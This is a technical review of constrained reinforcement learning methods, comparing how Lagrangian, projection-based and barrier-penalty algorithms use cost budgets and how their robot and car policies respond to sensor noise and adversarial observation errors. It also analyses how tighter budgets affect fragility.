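The function h is positive in safe states and zero at the hazard boundary. If h is the distance to a wall and α = 0.1, a robot 10 metres away may come no closer than 9 metres in the next step, and a robot 1 metre away no closer than 0.9 metres. The filter also allows for a prediction error equal to some multiple of the model's uncertainty. If that allowance is 0.1 metres, the action must meet the distance limit even if the robot ends up 0.1 metres nearer the wall than predicted.

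This creates a margin in metres, but Narava and colleagues designed the allowance to cover errors in the model, and the filter still starts from the observed state. If a sensor overstates the distance to the wall by half a metre, the whole calculation shifts by half a metre.

### Methods that treat the limit differently

Some recent methods deliberately stay inside the limit. Yang and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as slack runs out. (The initials of their method are also PCPO, but here PCPO always means the projection method.) While a policy has slack, the penalty is −(1/τ) × log(slack), where τ is a constant that sets its strength. One more unit of cost then has an effective price of

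1 / (τ × slack).

Training settles where this marginal penalty equals the reward gained from one more unit of cost. If that reward is λ*, the remaining slack is 1/(τλ*). With τ = 20 and λ* = 0.05, the slack is 1, whether the budget is 5 or 250. The policy gives up roughly λ* times the slack in reward, which is 1/τ. This agrees with the bound that Yang and colleagues prove, which has a 1/τ term for each constraint.

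A pure logarithm would make the penalty infinite at the limit. To keep training stable, Yang and colleagues replace the logarithm with a straight line of slope τ once the slack falls below 1/τ². A policy can therefore still cross the limit, with a high but finite penalty.

The paper's argument against Lagrangian methods is partly mistaken. It describes the Lagrangian penalty as zero whenever the constraint holds, but a positive multiplier penalizes cost on both sides of the limit. Lagrangian methods do lack a penalty per unit of cost that rises as the slack shrinks.

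Yang and colleagues' method also adds an exploration bonus when the cost is near the limit. The bonus is larger for actions that change future cost a lot, in either direction, and such actions mostly occur close to hazards. The design could therefore increase budget slack while bringing the policy closer to hazards. This remains a conjecture, because they report costs and rewards but no distances.

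IP3O, the method of Hazra and colleagues, turns the penalty into a mild incentive below the limit. If x is the predicted cost minus the budget, the penalty is

η × x for x ≥ 0, and η × α × (exp(x/α) − 1) for x < 0.

Above the limit, each unit of cost has the constant price η. Below it, the price fades to η × exp(−slack/α), so a policy gains little from being extremely cautious. The resting point follows as before:

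slack = α × log(η/λ*).

If η is twice λ*, the slack is about 0.35 for α = 0.5 and 0.07 for α = 0.1, in units of cost. Hazra and colleagues state that their method has the same solutions as the original problem whenever η is at least λ*. This cannot be right when η is larger than λ*, because just inside the limit one more unit of slack is worth η and reduces reward by only λ*. The policy therefore does better by moving away from the limit, which is presumably what a safety incentive should achieve.

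In their experiments, which all used a cost limit of 25, the results depended on α. On two speed-limited robots, the policies earned more reward with α = 0.1 than with α = 0.5 but frequently exceeded the limit, and raising α above 0.5 improved compliance little. The navigation tasks used α = 0.1 and also had frequent violations. These may have occurred because a slack of 0.07 would be far too small to cover the errors in estimating cost.

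To motivate their method, Hazra and colleagues draw a robot that can reach a rock by a short path beside a pond or by a longer, safer one. The picture illustrates distance from a hazard, but the method's penalty depends only on total cost. The penalty would favour the longer path if the robot sometimes fell into the water during training, but a robot that took the short path and never fell in would incur no cost and have almost no incentive to switch.

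*CSPO* speeds up recovery from violations without changing the optimum. While the cost exceeds the limit, it increases the multiplier in proportion to the excess divided by ‖g_c‖², the squared norm of the cost gradient. The correction is therefore weaker, and less likely to overshoot, where the cost is more sensitive to the policy's parameters. For the simulated Humanoid robot, recovery took an average of 2.3 rounds of training where the cost was less sensitive and 6.2 where it was more sensitive. The extra term disappears once the cost is within the limit, so it does not push the policy to keep a margin below it.

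The boundary-seeking method that Fan and colleagues published in August 2026 removes slack on purpose. Its update has one part that raises reward while holding cost constant and another that pushes the cost towards the limit from whichever side it is on. Fan and colleagues show that this amounts to a Lagrangian update with the price

λ = ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖² + η × (V_c(π) − κ) / ‖g_c‖,

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 0) with η = 1, the price is 0.75 at the limit, 0 at a slack of 3, and −0.5 at a slack of 5. At a negative price the update treats cost as something worth having. An ordinary multiplier stops at zero and can't do this.

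Fan and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the cost converges to the limit from either side. On their single test task, the practical version earned more reward than the two existing methods that stayed well below the limit. They measure success by the absolute difference between cost and limit, so a policy that exceeds the limit by 2 scores the same as one that stays 2 below it. That suits a method for finding the optimum, but an operator who has to respect the limit would prefer the policy below it.

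### Measured costs with correct observations

According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in the comparison OpenAI made when it introduced Safety Gym in 2019. *CSPO* has a much newer comparison on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. Navigation episodes last 1,000 steps, so the limit allows violations on 2.5% of steps. The table gives average costs over the last 100 rounds of training for seven of the tasks.

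| Task | Lagrangian (PPO) | PID-Lagrangian | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.3 | 25.3 | 19.6 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 25.5 | 26.4 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| Hopper | 22.6 | 21.4 | 28.1 | 7.1 |
| CarButton | 25.8 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.8 | 24.6 | 27.4 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 24.1 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.0 | 25.1 | 26.9 | 23.7 |

Averaged over these tasks, the costs are 24.4 for the Lagrangian method, 25.6 for PID-Lagrangian and 25.5 for CPO, so none of the three generally leaves slack. Their typical distances from the limit, in either direction, differ more, at 1.4 for the Lagrangian method, 2.1 for PID-Lagrangian and 4.0 for CPO. One would expect this pattern if CPO had persistent prediction errors that a multiplier would have corrected, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Each figure comes from only five training runs, and some are very uncertain.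 For example, the 95% interval for the Lagrangian method on PointButton extends 4.7 on either side of the average.

The other projection-based methods also finished on both sides of the limit. PCPO had a cost of 18.5 on Ant and 14.7 on Humanoid, but its rewards there were 45% and 27% below those of the Lagrangian method, so the low costs seem to reflect unfinished learning more than caution. On PointGoal, PCPO's cost was 27.1. FOCOPS had a cost of 20.3 on HalfCheetah, but 26.7 on Humanoid, 30.2 on Swimmer, 30.8 on PointGoal and 31.0 on CarGoal. The low speed of the FOCOPS cars in CarRun therefore doesn't show that the method generally produces cautious policies.

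Some methods designed to stay inside the limit still exceeded it. IPO, an older method with a logarithmic barrier, exceeded the limit in eight of the nine tasks and reached a cost of 34.7 on CarButton. C-TRPO, which reshapes CPO's trust region in a way that is meant to contain only safe policies, reached 34.8 on the same task. EPO, whose penalty adapts during training, kept the most consistent slack on the five locomotion tasks, with costs between 10.9 and 19.2. On the four navigation tasks its costs were between 24.2 and 25.2, so even its slack depended on the task.

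A policy that uses its whole cost budget isn't necessarily close to the best one, even though the best policy provably has no slack. On PointGoal, PID-Lagrangian earned a reward of 6.4 at a cost of 25.1, while CSPO earned 23.8 at a cost of 23.7. On Hopper, CSPO earned about as much reward as CPO at a quarter of the cost.

Yang and colleagues used much larger limits, set at half the cost of a policy trained without a constraint. They trained each method six times on four speed-limited robots.

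| Task | Cost limit | Lagrangian (TRPO) | FOCOPS | IPO | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 259 | 254 | 247 | 239 |
| Walker | 333 | 295 | 386 | 344 | 313 |
| Ant | 465 | 467 | 443 | 505 | 449 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 515 | 518 | 476 | 432 |

Their early penalty left 3% to 6% of the budget unused in every task and earned the highest reward of the seven methods they compared on Hopper and Walker. Its costs were fairly consistent between runs, whereas the Lagrangian method's average cost on HalfCheetah was 515, with a 95% interval of ±294. FOCOPS exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah here but stayed below it in the *CSPO* experiments, where the limit was 25.

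The slack that Liu and colleagues found in their PID-Lagrangian policies is not directly comparable with the results from *CSPO*. They measured finished policies, whereas *CSPO* averages over the last rounds of training, when the policies were still changing and deliberately randomizing their actions. An average cost of 25 over 100 rounds can also come from policies whose costs swing between 15 and 35, and an operator deploys only one of them.

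## Lagrangian and projection-based policies compared under the same errors

Besides the policies they trained with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian below), Liu and colleagues tested three other methods on the two car tasks in 2022, again with ε = 0.05. FOCOPS uses both a multiplier and a projection. Constrained variational policy optimization (CVPO) works similarly, first calculating improved action probabilities that respect the cost limit and then fitting the network to them. SAC-Lagrangian combines a multiplier with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that gives the policy a bonus, weighted by α, for acting randomly.

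Average results on Car-Run, where episodes last 200 steps:

| Method | Reward, correct readings | Cost, correct readings | Cost under cost-maximising error | Cost under reward-maximising error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 561 | 0.16 | 184 | 184 |
| FOCOPS | 509 | 0.00 | 27 | 25 |
| CVPO | 530 | 0.02 | 23 | 14 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.1 | 545 | 0.32 | 168 | 159 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.01 | 521 | 0.19 | 73 | 22 |
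| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.001 | 516 | 0.47 | 90 | 87 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.0001 | 435 | 0.00 | 42 | 15 |

Average results on Car-Circle, where episodes last 300 steps:

| Method | Reward, correct readings | Cost, correct readings | Cost under cost-maximising error | Cost under reward-maximising error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 447 | 1.32 | 39 | 89 |
| FOCOPS | 304 | 0.00 | 31 | 49 |
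| CVPO | 412 | 0.02 | 98 | 52 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.1 | 414 | 1.04 | 113 | 44 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.01 | 437 | 0.94 | 93 | 35 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.001 | 437 | 1.15 | 66 | 54 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.0001 | 370 | 5.23 | 84 | 53 |

Both kinds of error push every method over the limit of 5 in both tasks. With correct readings, only one average exceeds it, the 5.23 for SAC-Lagrangian with the smallest bonus. Its standard deviation is 11, so a few bad episodes or one badly trained policy could account for the excess.

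The methods' ranking by cost depends on both the task and the error. Under the cost-maximising error, CVPO's cost was an eighth of PPO-Lagrangian's on Car-Run but two and a half times PPO-Lagrangian's on Car-Circle. Under the action-changing error, which Liu and colleagues tried on every method except SAC-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian had the lowest cost in both tasks. On Car-Circle its cost was 4.9, compared with 20 for FOCOPS and 49 for CVPO.

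### How close each car drove to the speed limit

FOCOPS earned 9% less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Run and 32% less on Car-Circle, so its low costs may come from cautious driving rather than its update rule. On Car-Run, reward roughly indicates each car's speed.

Liu and colleagues also trained a PPO-Lagrangian car on noisy readings. Under the cost-maximising error, this car earned 584 and broke the speed limit on 184 of its 200 steps. The ordinary PPO-Lagrangian car, with correct readings, earned 561 and almost never broke the limit. If all the cars take about equally long to get up to speed, the limit corresponds to a reward between 561 and 584. On that assumption, the ordinary PPO-Lagrangian car drove at most 4% below the limit, the SAC-Lagrangian car with α = 0.1 drove 3% to 7% below it, the CVPO car 5% to 9%, and the FOCOPS car 9% to 13%. The PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian cars,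 which were closest to the limit, had by far the highest costs under error.

The cars also differed in how much they sped up. The cost-maximising error raised the reward by 64 for PPO-Lagrangian, 31 for FOCOPS and 7 for CVPO. If the FOCOPS car had started from a reward of 561, the same gain would have taken it to 592, and it would have broken the limit for most of the episode. Its low cost therefore seems to depend on its low normal speed. A CVPO car starting from 561 would have reached only 568, which may or may not be over the limit. CVPO may therefore have produced a policy that reacts less to wrong readings.

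The SAC-Lagrangian cars with α = 0.01 and α = 0.001 earned rewards of 521 and 516, between those of FOCOPS and CVPO, yet their costs under the cost-maximising error were about three times as high. This is the best evidence in the 2022 results that the training method matters beyond its effect on speed, but it is weak because the SAC-Lagrangian rewards varied much more. Their standard deviations were 23 and 47, against 1.6 for CVPO, so a few of those cars may have driven much closer to the limit than the average suggests. For α = 0.01, four cars with a cost of 46 and a fifth with a cost of 184 would reproduce both the reported average cost and its spread. Under the reward-maximising error, the same cars had a cost of 22, slightly less than the FOCOPS cars.

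The advantage also disappears on Car-Circle, where CVPO and SAC-Lagrangian with α = 0.1 earned almost the same reward (412 and 414). CVPO had a lower cost under the cost-maximising error (98 against 113) but a higher cost under the reward-maximising error (52 against 44).

Equal rewards on Car-Circle don't imply equal hazard distances, however. A car that drives in a circle of radius ρ at speed v earns

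v × ρ / (1 + |ρ − R|)

per step, where R is the radius of the target circle. Suppose R is 10 metres and the car circles at 9 metres, which earns 4.5v. If it moves in to 8.5 metres, it earns 3.4v, about a quarter less. It would lose the same amount by staying at 9 metres and driving a quarter slower, but only the smaller circle takes it further from the edge of the safe region. The low reward of the FOCOPS cars is compatible with either.

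### The same rule can produce stronger or weaker errors

Liu and colleagues used the same ε for every method, but they chose the observation errors separately for each policy, using estimates of the value of each action under that policy. SAC and CVPO learn these estimates during training. PPO does not need them, so the researchers had to train them separately. Poor estimates would make a policy look more robust than it is.

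PPO-Lagrangian's result on Car-Circle is probably a case of this, since the error meant to maximise cost did less than half as much harm as the one meant to maximise reward. A fairer comparison uses each method's worst result under either error. On Car-Circle, this is 49 for FOCOPS, 89 for PPO-Lagrangian, 98 for CVPO and between 66 and 113 for SAC-Lagrangian, so the large gap between PPO-Lagrangian and CVPO nearly disappears. On Car-Run, the ranking hardly changes because the two errors did similar harm to most of the policies.

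The methods also differ in ways unrelated to how they enforce the limit. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS learn only from new data from the current policy, while SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO reuse old data, which could affect how smooth the resulting policy is. Costs also vary widely among methods that all use a multiplier, from 42 to 184 on Car-Run, so the choice of family can't be the main influence on fragility there.

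### Why more random actions did not help

Liu and colleagues varied SAC-Lagrangian's entropy bonus, which rewards more random actions, to see whether policies with higher entropy would resist errors better. They concluded that higher entropy did not help, but gave no reason.

There was some reason to expect more randomness to help, because it makes a policy smoother in the sense used in Liu and colleagues' theorems, which lowers the theorems' upper bounds on harm.

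The car's speed, however, depends on many actions in a row. Suppose an error raises the average throttle by 0.05, while random variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 at each step. Over 100 independent steps, the random variation mostly cancels out, and the standard deviation of the average throttle falls to 0.02, but the shift stays at 0.05. If the testers used each policy's average action, as is common with SAC, the test had none of this randomness.

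The bonus may also have been too small to matter at most settings. For a car with two controls, doubling the spread of both raises the entropy by 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4. This adds 0.14 per step to the bonus with α = 0.1 and 0.0014 with α = 0.001, compared with a reward of about 2.7 per step on Car-Run. The differences between the lower settings may therefore be largely due to chance in training. With α = 0.0001, the reward on Car-Run had a standard deviation of 137, which would arise if four cars scored 503 and the fifth scored 161. The cost of 42 in that row isn't evidence of robustness, because a car that has barely learned to drive can't easily exceed the speed limit.

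The results do not show that randomness is harmful either. The setting with the largest bonus had the highest cost on Car-Run, but it also produced the fastest SAC-Lagrangian car. On Car-Circle, it had the highest cost under one error and the second lowest under the other.

### Comparisons that include CPO

CPO was missing from the 2022 experiment. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues measured the violation rates of PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, CVPO and FOCOPS on PointGoal and CarCircle under nine kinds of observation error at four sizes. The table shows results for an adversary who knew the policy and the physics of the environment, and for one who knew neither.

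| Task, adversary's knowledge and ε | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CVPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, full, 0.01 | 19.8% | 25.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% |
| PointGoal, full, 0.15 | 72.6% | 67.4% | 80.4% | 71.8% |
| PointGoal, none, 0.15 | 19.8% | 26.2% | 19.2% | 27.4% |
| CarCircle, full, 0.01 | 22.2% | 15.2% | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| CarCircle, full, 0.15 | 65.8% | 56.4% | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| CarCircle, none, 0.15 | 22.0% | 18.4% | 17.6% | 19.2% |

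On PointGoal with full knowledge, CVPO had the fewest violations and CPO the most when the error ε was smallest, but the two switched places when ε was largest.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are the clearest representatives of the two families here, and which one has more violations depends on the task. Across nine kinds of error at four sizes each, CPO had more violations in 31 of 36 comparisons on PointGoal, while PPO-Lagrangian had more in 32 of 36 on CarCircle. These counts are weaker evidence than they look because Jiang and colleagues appear to have trained only one policy per method for each task, so a single policy unusually prone to violations would affect all 36 comparisons. Each figure also comes from 500 runs, so chance alone can produce differences of about 6 percentage points.

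The CPO policy on PointGoal may have been prone to violations even without errors. Under the smallest action-changing error, which should do little harm, it had violations in 8.0% of runs, compared with 6.0% for PPO-Lagrangian and 2.6% for CVPO. Settling this would require the violation rates under correct readings, which are missing. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the methods are similarly vulnerable, which is a fair reading of their results.

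Jiang and colleagues also tested the cost-maximising and reward-maximising errors from 2022, but used a single set of estimates, learned with PPO-Lagrangian, for all four methods. At ε = 0.15, the cost-maximising errors caused violations in 23.6% of the PPO-Lagrangian policy's runs on PointGoal, the lowest rate of the four, and in 54.3% on CarCircle, the highest. The PointGoal result is surprising because errors based on PPO-Lagrangian estimates might be expected to be most effective against that policy.

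### Random noise in driving and walking tasks

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and three other constrained methods in simulated traffic reconstructed from real recordings. Each step in which the car collided or was off the road added 2 to the cost. With correct sensor readings, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had nearly equal average costs, 2.00 and 2.03, although CPO earned more reward, 76 against 65. They then added Gaussian noise to the distance sensors and ran 500 traffic scenarios at each noise level. CPO's cost rose to over 10 even at fairly low noise, and the other methods' costs also rose.

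Keswani and Bhattacharyya also trained a version of CPO whose policy receives a prediction of how many steps remain until the next violation. Its cost stayed below 3 at every noise level they tested. Both versions use CPO's update rule, so changing the policy's input was enough to change its cost by a factor of more than three. Noise also changed the actions of the version with the prediction much less. That version earned 11% less reward without noise, so it may also have driven more cautiously.

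Other noise experiments don't compare the two families. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses 10,000 episodes for each combination of policy and noise level, far more than the other studies, but both of its constrained policies use a multiplier. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) adds noise to a walking robot's observations while training two other constrained methods, CRPO and PCRPO. Both earn less reward as a result, but this doesn't show how noise affects policies that encounter it only after training.

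None of these experiments includes PCPO, and none matches the policies on reward or distance from hazards before adding errors, so they can't be used to rank Lagrangian and projection-based methods. On a task like Car-Run, researchers could try to match the policies by adjusting each method's budget until all the cars drive at the same speed. That would work only if changing the budget changes how close a car drives to the limit.

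## Whether a smaller budget makes a policy more fragile

Cutting a budget from 5% of steps to 0.1% may make a policy keep further from a hazard, so that a faulty sensor adds fewer violations. Total violations can still be a larger multiple of the budget, because the budget has shrunk proportionally more. In some tasks, a smaller budget does not increase the distance. Existing theory does not show which case is typical, since the episode bound of Liu and colleagues contains the budget, κ, only as an added constant.

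### A robot beside a painted line

A simple model, meant as an illustration and not fitted to any data, shows how the measures come apart. A robot drives alongside a painted line and earns more reward the closer it gets, but each step on the wrong side of the line costs 1. Its distance from the line varies from step to step and follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation σ = 10 cm. The policy can choose m but not σ. It uses its whole budget, so it picks the m at which the share of unsafe steps equals the budget b:

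Φ(−m/σ) = b,

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its centre. For a budget of 5%, m is 16.4 cm.

Now suppose the position sensor becomes noisier after training and the spread rises by half, to 15 cm, around the same mean. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of about 11 cm would cause this increase if they passed fully into the robot's position. The share of unsafe steps becomes Φ(−m/(1.5σ)).

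| Budget | Mean distance | Unsafe steps with the noisier sensor | Increase in percentage points | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.7 cm | 32.6% | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 16.4 cm | 13.6% | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 23.3 cm | 6.0% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 30.9 cm | 2.0% | 1.9 | 20 |

The last column rises steadily as the budget shrinks, so a robot with a tight budget exceeds it by a far larger factor. Fragility, the rise in cost, peaks at 9.7 points for a budget of about 11% and declines as the budget shrinks further. The total share of unsafe steps falls with every cut in the budget, so an operator who pays for each violation would prefer the robot with the 0.1% budget. An operator who has promised a regulator that violations will stay near the limit would find that robot the hardest to justify, because it exceeds its budget by the largest factor.

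A constant bias has a similar effect. If the sensor always overstates the distance to the line by 5 cm, or half a standard deviation, the robot drives 5 cm closer to it than it would with accurate readings.

| Budget | Unsafe steps with the biased sensor | Increase in percentage points | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43.1% | 18.1 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 12.6% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.4 | 3.4 |
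| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Here the increase gets smaller with each budget cut, but the multiple still grows because a bell curve's height falls by a larger factor with each equal step away from the centre. The height z standard deviations from the centre is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so moving half a standard deviation inwards multiplies it by exp(z/2 − 1/8). That factor is 1.2 at the distance a 25% budget requires and 4.1 at the distance a 0.1% budget requires.

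### How much depends on the model's assumptions

The growing multiple comes from the bell curve, not from budgets in general. The next table applies the same 5 cm bias to two other distributions with the same standard deviation. A uniform distribution makes all distances within about 17 cm of the mean equally likely and all others impossible. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, so large deviations are more common.

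| Budget | Bell curve | Uniform | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 19.4% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

With the uniform distribution, the bias adds 14.4 percentage points to the share of unsafe steps whatever the budget, so tightening the budget does not reduce fragility. At a budget of 0.1%, the robot's share of unsafe steps reaches 145 times its limit. With the Laplace distribution, the bias doubles the share of unsafe steps at all three budgets, so the multiple does not grow as the budget shrinks. Predicting the effect of a budget cut therefore requires knowing how often a policy makes unusually close approaches, which cannot be determined from an average distance.

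The fixed spread is a stronger assumption, because a policy can also meet a tighter budget by driving more precisely instead of further away. Precision lets it stay close to the line, where the reward is. Suppose the robot with the 5% budget has a spread of 10 cm, while the robot with the 1% budget has learned to keep its spread to 5 cm. The second robot then needs a mean distance of only 11.6 cm, compared with 16.4 cm for the first. The 5 cm bias raises the first robot's unsafe steps by 7.6 percentage points and the second's by 8.2, so the robot with the tighter budget is more fragile even when measured by added violations.

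The model also assumes that errors pass fully into the robot's position, that the policy spends its whole budget, and that a near miss incurs no cost. Real policies depart from all these assumptions, and the errors in experiments can be much larger than half a standard deviation. In a 2022 experiment, random noise raised the average cost of the car in Car-Run from 0.16 to 16.7 over 200 steps. If the car's speed followed a bell curve, its spread would have had to grow to about 2.3 times its original size. Under the same assumption, the cost-maximising error, which raised the cost to 184, would have had to shift the speed by at least 4.6 standard deviations. Cutting the budget from 1% to 0.1% adds only about 0.8 standard deviations of distance, which gives little protection against a shift that large.

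### Budgets of zero

A budget of zero does not necessarily keep a policy well away from hazards if training is free of noise. In the driving task, the best policy under a zero budget holds exactly 100 km/h, which gives it a hazard distance of zero.

In this idealised case, a smaller budget makes the car more fragile. With a budget of κ, the best policy drives at full speed for κ steps and holds exactly 100 km/h for the other 200 − κ. If the speedometer reads slightly too low, the car exceeds the limit on those other steps too. The total cost under the fault is therefore 200 at any budget, and the added cost is 200 − κ, which is 150 for a budget of 50, 195 for a budget of 5 and 200 for a budget of zero.

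With noise during training, a zero budget protects the policy against later errors, but only up to the size of those in training. Suppose random errors of up to 2 km/h in either direction affect the car's speed while it learns. A car aiming for the 100 km/h limit would exceed it on about half its steps, so a zero budget forces the car to aim for 98 km/h. If the random errors later disappear and the speedometer develops a constant bias of 2 km/h, the car travels at exactly 100 km/h and still incurs no cost. At a bias of 3 km/h, it exceeds the limit on every step.

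If the training noise instead follows a bell curve, a violation remains possible at any distance from the limit. In practice, training pushes the policy away from the limit less once violations become too rare to appear in the data. Liu and colleagues collected 40,000 steps for each round of training on the car tasks. A policy that keeps 4.1 standard deviations from the limit would violate it about once per round on average, and many rounds would contain no violations.

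A simple Lagrangian method also makes a policy with a zero budget more cautious. The multiplier falls only when cost is below the budget, which cannot happen when the budget is zero, so each violation in training permanently raises the penalty on cost. In noisy training, the multiplier keeps rising until violations stop, whereas in noise-free training it stays constant once the policy has settled exactly on the limit.

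Experiments by Liu and colleagues partly test the claim that training noise creates distance, although with a budget of 5 rather than zero. The car they trained on randomly disturbed readings earned 557 with correct readings, compared with 561 for the ordinary car, so it probably drove slightly slower. Under the same random noise, its average cost was 1.0, compared with 16.7 for the ordinary car. Yet under the cost-maximising error, it broke the limit about as often as the ordinary car. It had learned to allow for random errors, which mostly cancel out, and that allowance was too small for errors that all push in one direction.

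### Budgets too large to matter

At the other extreme, a budget can be so large that there are no tempting policies, and the theorem of Fan and colleagues no longer applies. Once the budget covers the lowest-cost policy that maximises reward, that policy is also the best constrained one, and raising the budget further does not change where the policy goes.

Suppose a delivery robot's most rewarding route has an expected cost of 30, and a faulty sensor adds 12. The robot takes this route whether its budget is 30, 60 or 150, so its fragility is 12 in each case. The fault raises the expected cost to 42, which exceeds the budget of 30 but not the two larger ones. Within this range, a smaller budget makes the robot more likely to break its limit but no more fragile.

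Even when a budget binds, tightening it may not change how fragile the policy is. For the courier robot, a tighter budget only makes trips across the flooded field less frequent.

### Fewer violations to learn from

The argument so far assumes that training works equally well at every budget. That may be optimistic, because a policy learns what is dangerous from its own violations, and a tight budget leaves it fewer of them. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that this makes safety partly self-defeating, which they call the safety paradox. As a policy becomes safer, violations become rarer in its data, so its estimates of danger get worse, which in turn makes it less safe.

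Their analysis concerns an estimate of how soon the policy will next break the constraint. If N is the number of steps until the first violation starting from a state x, the estimate is of

F(x) = E[γᴺ].

With γ = 0.97, the value in their experiments, F is about 0.74 if the violation is 10 steps away and about 0.05 if it is 100 steps away. Suppose the program estimates F by averaging γᴺ over K independent runs from x. Their Theorem 1 states that the expected relative error is at most

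|ln γ| × σ_N / √K + (ln γ)² × σ_N² / γ^μ,

where μ and σ_N are the mean and standard deviation of N. Their Theorem 2 states that, under some further conditions, a safer policy has a larger σ_N. "Safer" here means less likely to move closer to a violation at each step. Since a safer policy also takes longer to reach the violation, both changes raise the limit on the error.

For example, a robot might start 10 steps from a hazard and follow a random walk, moving one step towards the hazard with probability p and one step away otherwise. With p = 0.9, it reaches the hazard after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. With p = 0.6, the average is 50 and the standard deviation 35. For K = 100, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the limit in Theorem 1 from about 2% to about 520%, and the actual standard error of the estimate from 0.8% to 6%. The error grows as the robot becomes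 safer, but far less than the limit does. A larger upper limit alone does not prove that the error has grown.

Theorem 2 also applies only to states that are far from a violation but from which the policy will eventually commit one. But a sensor error does most harm near a hazard, for instance at the last point where braking still works. A policy that rarely goes near a hazard collects little data there, so its estimates there could also be worse, but the theorems do not cover this effect.

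To test the idea, Yang, Teh and colleagues trained a second policy to seek out violations while still behaving much like the main one. When more than 95% of recent states appeared safe, the second policy collected half of the data. The total amount of data stayed the same, and a weighting scheme corrected for the changed mixture. They compared this method, SAC-FDPI, with SAC-FPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each. SAC-FPI is identical except that it lacks the second policy.

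Late in training, violations made up less than 1% of SAC-FPI's data in nearly all tasks, and about ten times that share of SAC-FDPI's data in most. SAC-FDPI also estimated danger more accurately in the four tasks where the researchers measured this. On PointGoal, its average cost per episode was 0.09, versus 0.61 for SAC-FPI, at nearly the same reward. On PointPush, the costs were 0.44 and 0.78, but they varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

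Lowering the threshold for calling in the second policy from 98% to 95% and then to 90%, which brings it in more often, reduced the average cost across eight tasks from 0.007 to 0.003 and then to 0.001. These costs are fractions of the cost of an unconstrained PPO policy. At a threshold of 50%, the average rose to 0.020, almost entirely because of one task, CarPush.

These results support the claim that more examples of violations improve estimates and can lower costs. They are weaker evidence that a smaller budget worsens estimates, because the cost limit was zero throughout and only the data changed. Despite the paradox, SAC-FPI also reached an average cost of 0.00 on the speed-limited HalfCheetah robot without any help. Every policy received correct observations, so the experiment did not test whether poor estimates make a policy more fragile to sensor errors. They plausibly do, since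 sensor errors can carry a policy into states it seldom visited in training.

Rare violations also make it harder to tell whether a policy meets its budget. If violations were independent, a 5% violation rate would produce about 2,000 violations in 40,000 steps, and the standard error would be about 2% of the measured rate. At a 0.1% rate, there would be about 40 violations, and the standard error would be 16% of the measured rate. Real violations come in clusters, so the actual standard errors are larger.

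### Experiments with different cost limits

The direct test would be to train the same method on the same task at several budgets, apply the same observation error to each policy, and compare the costs. A search found no such experiment, though one may exist. Liu and colleagues used a limit of 5 throughout, which allows violations on 5% of steps in Drone-Run but only 1.7% in the Circle tasks, where episodes are longer. The robots, goals and hazards also differ between these tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the budget.

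*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer in form. It trains a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart with a baseline, apparently the cost limit, of 2 in one version and 0.5 in another. But the two versions also define cost differently. The version with the baseline of 2 assigns a cost to moving the cart too far from the centre and adds a penalty of 10 for ending the episode early, while the other version also assigns a cost to tilting the pole by more than 8 degrees. The disturbance is a random change in gravity, which alters the physics but leaves the observations correct.

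Other evidence comes from policies with correct observations. Yang, Teh and colleagues ran several familiar methods with a cost limit of zero, whereas the *CSPO* experiments used a limit of 25 on many of the same tasks. The table shows average results over the last tenth of training with the limit of zero.

| Method | PointGoal cost | PointGoal reward | HalfCheetah cost | HalfCheetah reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
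| CPO | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 855 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.55 | 3.8 | 2.67 | 2,234 |
| FOCOPS | 3.16 | 1.9 | 34.15 | 2,606 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 14.7 | 0.00 | 2,784 |
| SAC-FDPI | 0.09 | 25.8 | 0.00 | 2,832 |

On PointGoal, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS had costs between 22 and 31 at the limit of 25, so the stricter limit probably explains much of the reduction, although the two studies differ in other settings. These three methods also earned very little reward at the limit of zero. A robot that hardly pursues its goal has few chances to enter a hazard. It might well resist observation errors too, but robustness of this kind would be a poor argument for small budgets.

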